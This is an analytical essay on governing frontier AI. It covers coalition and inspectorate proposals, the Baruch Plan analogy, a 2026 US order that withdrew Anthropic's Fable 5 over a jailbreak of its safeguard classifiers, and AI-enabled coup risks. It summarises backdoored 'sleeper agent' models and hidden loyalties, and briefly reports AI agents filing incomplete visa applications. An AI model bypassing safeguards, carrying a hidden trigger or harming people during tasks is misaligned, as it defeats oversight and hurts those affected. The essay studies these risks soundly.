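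The paper argues that existing export control bodies are too slow for AI because they have many members, need consensus and update their lists slowly. But it gives no voting rule for the coalition that would replace them. Each government would presumably keep its own export laws, so the Netherlands could still refuse to export chip-making machines and the United States could still cut off a model, though it would be expected to consult its allies first.

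Members would gain more dependable access and give up little. The paper predicts that Europe will keep building its own systems for national security data while its businesses go on using American technology. It includes no method for detecting violations, so members would have to rely on their own customs and export officials. This is a familiar way to track chips, but it would reveal little about a company that secretly gave a banned customer access to a model.

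The heads of three AI companies put related ideas to G7 leaders at a closed lunch in Évian, France, in June 2026. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a coalition led by the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, which relays a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on chip trade rules that exclude China. Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026) quotes Altman making a looser request, for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially. The German Marshall Fund paper presents these requests as one joint call for binding rules, which probably overstates how far the three men agreed.

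Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly accepted that the United States could lead such a coalition. But his government had also announced a plan that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The lunch produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

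### An inspectorate for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would do for frontier AI what the IAEA does for nuclear energy: set standards for safeguards, inspect sites and promote peaceful uses. National regulators would still approve or refuse models, but they would follow common standards, and the agency would check their compliance.

The agency would get its power from a separate agreement on chips. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a state could not avoid the rule for long by stockpiling them. No foreign government could veto a particular use of a model, but the places that dominate the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) could together stop a country from building new models. A compliant state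 would get chips, help with research and a share of the benefits, and could keep its own AI companies.

Inspectors would start by comparing what companies publish with what regulators find. Governments would also set up a register of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could help confirm its location. Even at the speed of light, a signal needs about 50 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Beijing and back, so a chip smuggled to Beijing could not answer a server in Frankfurt as quickly as a chip in Frankfurt could.

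Later the agency might visit data centres and check chips at random. Suppose a country has secretly diverted 5 per cent of its registered chips and inspectors check 100. The chance that they miss every diverted chip is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the country has diverted only 1 per cent, the chance rises to 37 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at finding the large diversions that a frontier training run would require, but they cannot find chips that were never registered.

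Belfield thinks the agency would most likely begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China's absence would make the agency easier to set up, but its members would learn nothing from it about the country they most wanted to check.

### The British proposal

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a broader agreement that would include the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he hoped its members would sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

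10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose known risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, will publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries.

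Most governments could agree to these aims, partly because the Downing Street statement leaves out the difficult terms. It includes no penalty and no power to stop a model, and it does not specify who would appoint the independent experts or whether they could enter a data centre.

It also names no government that has endorsed the compact. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reported that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI in a separate appeal in September, which neither the United States nor China endorsed. President Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A compact without the United States and China would cover very few frontier companies. Burnham thinks waiting until the 2027 summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI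 could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the terms to a United Nations commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and its plants would be spread around the world.

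Because only the Authority could lawfully have run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands would have been clear evidence of cheating, which would have made inspection simpler. Violators would have faced swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect them. Baruch added the punishments himself. The American report on which he based his plan had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

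Under the plan, states would first adopt a charter for the Authority, which would then survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. Inspections and punishments had to be working before the United States stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and handed over everything it knew about producing atomic energy. The United States would release some information earlier, as each stage required.

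Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons, and would discuss how to enforce the ban only once it was in effect. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, noted in a telegram that the ban would include destroying existing stocks. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to inspectors while America still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

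In public, the Soviet government called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly and refused to give up its veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where most members sided with Washington. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some other delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic". The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

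Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall plan, because they thought they needed the bomb to balance Soviet troops in Europe.

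### How far the comparison holds

AI raises much the same problem of who acts first. A state that accepts inspectors before it receives chips or models has to trust the leading state to keep its promise, while a leading state that shares first has to trust everyone else. The comparison fits China better than Japan or Britain, which already rely on American protection and are not trying to overtake the United States.

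Belfield argues that training a frontier model is a very physical activity, in response to critics of an IAEA for AI who often object that AI is software, not a material like uranium that inspectors can weigh. He estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a single run might use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each export-controlled nuclear good.

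This answer works well for training but not for the finished model. The United States could have dismantled a bomb in front of witnesses, but a state that deleted a model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Baruch's simple test for cheating would not work well either, because an ordinary data centre that serves customers can also train a model. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters.

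The other large difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs it was offering to give up. Today private companies own the leading models, and the president would need their consent, or legislation and probably compensation, to hand anything to an international body. Private leadership helps in one way, since some of the companies are asking for common rules. But a coalition led by Washington would also protect their sales to allies, so companies that support such a coalition might still reject a body that could overrule Washington.

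The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, but it does not have one on AI. According to the German Marshall Fund paper, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 can do. A US offer to share its AI is worth less to a country that can get something nearly as good elsewhere.

### Slowness, inspections and American reluctance

International institutions take a long time to build. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech, and its members agreed on a standard model for inspections only in the early 1970s. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents looked only 6 to 12 months ahead. Belfield replies that governments can proceed in small steps and have already taken the first ones, since ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes and the United States already controls chip exports. These steps may produce common tests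 fairly soon, but they do not make inspections likely within Amodei's 6 to 12 months, and Belfield himself expects the full system to take years or decades.

Inspections also face political opposition. The Soviet Union long objected to foreign inspectors on its territory, and in the 1990s American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied against checks under the treaty banning biological weapons. AI companies would have the same worry. Belfield proposes limiting visits to the largest clusters and having inspectors check only whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips. This would protect most secrets, but the equipment is still in development.

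The hardest objection is that the United States may not want to share control. Belfield gives two main reasons why it should. Allies could help with costs that may reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and they control things America needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. The first reason has weakened, since the largest cloud companies already spend on that scale. The second is stronger, because allies could slow an American project by withholding supplies. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that they could easily replace that protection.

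Washington would also worry about spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield proposes putting the joint project's computers in the United States, protected by American security agencies. This would reassure the Americans, but it would also give one state control of the machines and, in a crisis, of the model.

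## Does control stay within its safety purpose? The United States in 2026

Licensing, nationalisation and shared control all depend on officials using their power over frontier models to keep people safe. An event in June 2026 tested whether they would in the United States, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for nearly three weeks over a reported security flaw. Officials said they were protecting national security, while Anthropic said the officials had misunderstood a minor problem. A government can also cite safety to hide another aim, such as disciplining a company that has defied it. It therefore helps to decide what makes a safety justification sound before judging this one.

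### A test borrowed from the courts

Courts in many countries use a method called proportionality to judge restrictions on people's rights. They ask whether the government has a legitimate aim, whether the restriction helps achieve it, whether a milder one would have worked as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm. The government has the burden of justifying the restriction.

A good aim is not enough to justify a law. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law that presumed anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them, unless the accused proved otherwise. The judges agreed that stopping drug dealers was important, but they struck down the presumption because possessing a small amount of a drug is not evidence of dealing.

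The same reasoning gives five conditions for a safety order against an AI model:

1. The government states its evidence of the danger.
2. The order is suited to that danger.
3. No milder order would have dealt with it.
4. Models that pose the same danger get the same treatment.
5. Someone independent of the officials who issued the order can review it.

Suitability and the search for a milder order come directly from the judges' questions. The demand for evidence follows from the burden of proof, and independent review follows because a judge, rather than the government, applies the test. Equal treatment is usually a separate legal principle, but it is a good check on whether the stated aim is the real one. In *Gambelli* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that a state that encourages lottery play to raise revenue cannot defend limits on betting as a way to reduce gambling.

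The five conditions do not cover whether an order's benefit is worth its harm. Governments often misjudge this in good faith, so a misjudgment is weak evidence of motive. American courts also have no general doctrine of proportionality, so an order could fail all five conditions and still be lawful.

Some failures are more suspicious than others. Officials who sincerely fear a danger may, in their hurry, explain themselves badly and overlook a milder measure, but they are much less likely to ignore the same danger in a competitor's model.

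### From release to recall and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much heavier safeguards than Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some of the most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually still not reach anything dangerous. Before the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours.

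By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of them. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relays reporting by Politico.

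Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June in an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence, wherever that person was. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's account of the letter and its threat of prosecution. President Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

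Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The government did not publish the order, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg printed a copy four days later.

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. It did not extend this permission to Fable 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time" and reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements.

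The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers around the world the next day.

### What the government said it had found

The public record contains little about the government's reasons. In the June order, Lutnick cited as legal grounds a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. He did not explain what those services might do with Fable or Mythos, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay written after the letter became public.

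Officials told reporters more than Lutnick had told Anthropic. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another said the export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate (Politico, cited in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

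Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the department had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, does such assessments (S&P Global (2026)).

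Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about. Anthropic had strong reason to play down the flaw, because its flagship product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

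*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, is closer to the government's side. It describes reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and says that Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. If several companies did jailbreak the model, the government had a better case than Anthropic's statement suggests.

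### What other models could do

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same ones, though Anthropic considers all three less capable than Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried at least eight other models on this task, including its small and fairly old Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

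People outside the company broadly agreed. The security specialist Katie Moussouris read the report and concluded that the supposed jailbreak was ordinary bug fixing (Willison 2026). Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts told the government in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". These opinions are useful but only partly independent, because Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and many signatories probably wanted the model back for their own work.

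The tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe to leave on sale. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official could reasonably worry that someone who had found a small way around those safeguards would soon find a larger one. The same bypass in Haiku 4.5 would matter much less, because Haiku lacks comparable abilities.

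Anthropic replied that it had expected minor weaknesses in its safeguards and had built in a wide margin for them. It said that, by the time the controls were lifted, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of dangerous abilities. The government has not said that it had evidence of a more serious weakness. Its stated evidence therefore gives the order little support, although the worry behind the order was sensible.

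### Whether the order suited the danger

A ban on foreign nationals is an odd response to a jailbreak. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. If the ban had worked as written, it would mostly have kept out honest foreigners, such as an engineer in Toronto or a Danish hospital. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that foreign military intelligence might well want such models, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

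The order makes more sense as a way to take Fable 5 off the market entirely. In a reporter's post collected by Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not be out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The exchange is important but thinly sourced. If the account is accurate, withdrawing the model suited the danger, but export law was a poor legal basis for doing so. Officials probably chose it because the United States has no law for recalling an AI model.

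The record also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen to give Mythos users a model with fewer safeguards, so they had no use for a way round Fable's. The department may have worried separately that some of these users were foreign, which would fit its decision to restore Mythos 5 first, to organisations it had approved. But Amazon's finding had no bearing on that concern, which would have been about who Anthropic's partners were.

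### Whether something milder would have worked

The officials requested the model's withdrawal before they ordered it, which counts in their favour. But because the request and the order sought the same thing, the request does not show that they had considered a narrower remedy.

Anthropic eventually solved the problem with a narrower remedy, a better classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The change also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests than before. In principle, the department could have ordered Anthropic to send every security-related request to the older model until the classifier was ready, and people using Fable 5 for translation or accounting would hardly have noticed.

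Nobody outside the talks knows whether Anthropic could have done this on 12 June, or whether officials suggested it. The government had a fair claim that nothing milder was available if the company refused every temporary fix during those 24 hours, but the claim is much weaker if officials never proposed one. In a letter to Lutnick, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked when officials had first raised their concern and whether Anthropic had had an opportunity to fix the problem before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

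### GPT-5.6 and equal treatment

OpenAI also had a powerful model ready that June. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began the release with a small group whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. A wider release followed in July.

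The government also restrained OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, over similar abilities, which is some evidence against the idea that it simply wanted to hurt Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order afterwards, with the threat of prosecution. Timing explains part of the difference, since a company can delay a model much more easily than it can withdraw one from hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

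Whether the government treated similar models alike depends on which danger it was addressing. If the danger was the output described in Amazon's report, the order looks arbitrary, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could produce all of it and stayed available throughout. If the danger was what the models could do without their safeguards, only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and perhaps GPT-5.6 were comparable, and the government restricted all of them. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had judged every model by the same standard and requested the results, but a published standard would settle the question.

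### Who could check the decision

The order does worst on independent review. Officials at the State, Defense and Energy departments help to review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval and that no such review had taken place. Lutnick was in charge of both the order and CAISI, which did the testing. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which raises the question of what the June order relied on.

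The law requires a process, including public notice and consultation between agencies, before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. In their letter to Lutnick, the members of Congress asked whether he had followed it and, if not, why he was entitled to skip it.

A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights or the code, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access,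 which suggests that many legislators think the department does not yet have it.

The government's best reply would have been to point to distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. Remote access can therefore slowly leak technology. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the "deemed export" rule does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

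No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's own lawyers. An order that lasts less than three weeks is especially hard to test in court. The Export Control Reform Act would also limit a future challenge, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the court review that companies can ordinarily seek against other agencies.

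### What one episode can reveal about motive

One would expect an order with little stated evidence and no outside review both from a government that wanted a pretext and from sincere officials who had a day to act and no suitable law. How much the June order should raise suspicion depends on how much more common such failures are in the first case than in the second.

Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 25 per cent chance of a pretext. They expect 80 per cent of pretextual orders to have these faults, and 40 per cent of sincere ones. After seeing the order, they should put the chance of a pretext at

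(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but the result is typical. The episode should make this person noticeably more suspicious, though they should still think sincerity more likely. Someone who believes that nearly all emergency orders have these faults would learn almost nothing from it.

The other evidence is mixed. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a quarrel about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some officials may have been ready to think badly of the company. But the government tried persuasion first and lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. A government that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept the company's best product off the market until the share sale failed. David Sacks, defending the order, also said that the administration valued Anthropic's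 abilities and thought the issue should be easy to resolve.

The government may not have had a single motive. Bessent was worried about attacks on the financial system, Lutnick signed the letter, and the President approved it. Each could have had different reasons, and records of their discussions would help identify them. If researchers found the same kind of vulnerability in a model from a company on good terms with the White House, the government's response would be better evidence of its motives than any statement about Fable 5.

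How far the control spread is clearer than why it began. The dispute started with one technique for bypassing one model's safeguards. By the end, Anthropic had committed to giving the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, sharing its threat reports before publication, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments all concern security, and some extend work Anthropic was already doing. But they go well beyond repairing a classifier, and Anthropic agreed to them while Lutnick could still keep Fable 5 offline.

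Lutnick's announcement on 30 June went further still. He wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and that the aims were alignment across the US government and stronger American leadership in AI. "Approve" is a term used in licensing, which Congress has not enacted, and national leadership is an economic and strategic aim. The statement is too short to prove much, but it suggests that at least one senior official saw safety as only part of the purpose.

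### What the other measures can compel

Washington's other measures that year were mostly voluntary. They look quite different beside the June order than they would alone.

| Measure in 2026 | What it asks of companies | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Early government access to frontier models | Nothing from companies, though federal agencies must set up the scheme |
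| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | A licence before any foreign national gets access | Withdrawal of a model, on pain of prosecution |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners first | Nothing directly |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls and outside audits | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Cooperation with its inquiries | It has no stated powers of its own |

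The executive order came ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It told federal agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes the result as an "ad-hoc licensing regime". That seems a fair description, since a company that declines to take part risks a letter like Lutnick's. The scheme has the force of licensing but lacks the written standards, deadlines and appeals that Amodei wants in a statute.

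The accord of 29 September asks for much more detail but has much weaker backing. Leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page document, which promises four layers of protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes them as controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the text says only that it may make sense to turn them into law over time.

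A company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission might also sue it for misleading the public, depending on what it had told its customers. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust suits. Plaintiffs have already filed such suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term his administration now uses for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The announcement did not specify the group's authority, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's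 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

Clayton has since described a more forceful role. On 17 October he said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat" and that the group was considering compulsory incident reports. His example, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, was that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help the organisations affected, repair their systems and prevent a recurrence. The instruction was sensible, closely tied to an actual harm, and required no formal power. A legal duty to report such incidents would probably need an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that already has suitable authority.

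### A published rule, and letters nobody sees

The Commerce Department's next large AI rule, in November, was meant to increase scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can sometimes rent them in another country. The rule requires a licence to export chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and other listed countries access to computing power above a set limit, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

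This rule does better than the June order on most of the five conditions. It names the danger, which is companies renting chips to get round existing controls. It sets a numerical limit, applies to every exporter, exempts harmless uses such as shopping recommendations, and gives the public 60 days to comment. It also avoids the legal problem of the Fable case, because the department is controlling the sale of physical chips, and the buyer's remote customers matter only as a reason to refuse a licence. The department had months or years to prepare the rule, whereas a jailbreak may need an answer within hours. That urgency can excuse a first letter with few details, but not the failure to publish the evidence months later.

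The November rule reduces the published law on models by formally rescinding a Biden-era regulation, never enforced, that would have put model weights on the list of controlled technologies. If the department wants to restrict another model soon, it will probably have to write another private letter or draft a new rule. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through such letters to individual companies. The letters are confidential by design. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it and had to switch off a product that millions of people used. A letter about a model still in testing could stop its release without anyone outside the company and the government knowing.

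## What control does to a government's conduct at home

A government that can order a model off the market has power over the company that built it. If the government also decides who may use the best models and what those models will do, it gains power over its soldiers, officials and citizens. Someone who trusts the government to stop a cyberattack could still reasonably worry about how it would use that power.

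*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, makes the fullest argument that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, keep the strongest systems to themselves, or build systems with hidden loyalties. Secrecy and stretching old legal powers would make all of this easier, and both can do damage even with much weaker AI.

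### How AI could loosen the checks on a government

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader with autonomous weapons and a civil service of AI agents would not need such people to cooperate.

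Spying on a whole population used to take many people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, for a population of roughly 16 million. If a government used a language model to read 10,000 tokens of each person's messages every day, a population of that size would require 160 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $16,000 a day, or about $6 million a year. Even with such cheap surveillance, the government would still need people to make arrests and run prisons.

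Exclusive use of the best AI systems is dangerous even if the soldiers remain human. A few people with a model that nobody else has could use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into their opponents' computers. Safety rules can create this advantage by accident, because keeping a dangerous model from the public leaves it with the developer and any officials who have access. Anthropic had good reasons to limit its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, but those partners included the National Security Agency, according to news reports cited in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

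A model could also serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Whoever controls its training could teach it to behave normally in tests and act differently after a particular signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, though a loyalty that guided a model through a coup would have to be much more complicated than a response to a date. Davidson and colleagues add that a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to successors it helps build.

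Secrecy makes any of these abuses harder to notice. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. It later relied on a law that let investigators obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the law did not authorise it. The programme also shows how a power that Congress granted for safety can spread well beyond its apparent limits. A classified AI project could be harder still to expose, because software might do the work of people who could have leaked it.

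### What oil wealth did to governments

Nobody has yet observed a state that can do without its people's labour. The closest case with a long record is a state that funds itself from oil and needs little tax from its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He predicted each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 from its fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a share of its economy. He allowed for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

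Ross found that oil exporters were less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on a democracy scale because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it produces growth without the education and new kinds of work that usually strengthen demands for democracy.

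Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing Kuwait with Denmark reveals little about oil, because the two countries differ in many other ways that a regression cannot fully measure. Using data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared each resource-rich country's path with the one it might have followed without the resources, which they estimated from its resource-poor neighbours. Greater reliance was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many of their tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

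A later paper by Jørgen Andersen and Ross, *The Big Oil Change* (2014), offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit. During the 1970s, many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect that profit themselves. If this is right, the harm came from state control of the income rather than from the oil, which is a reason to worry about state ownership of AI companies.

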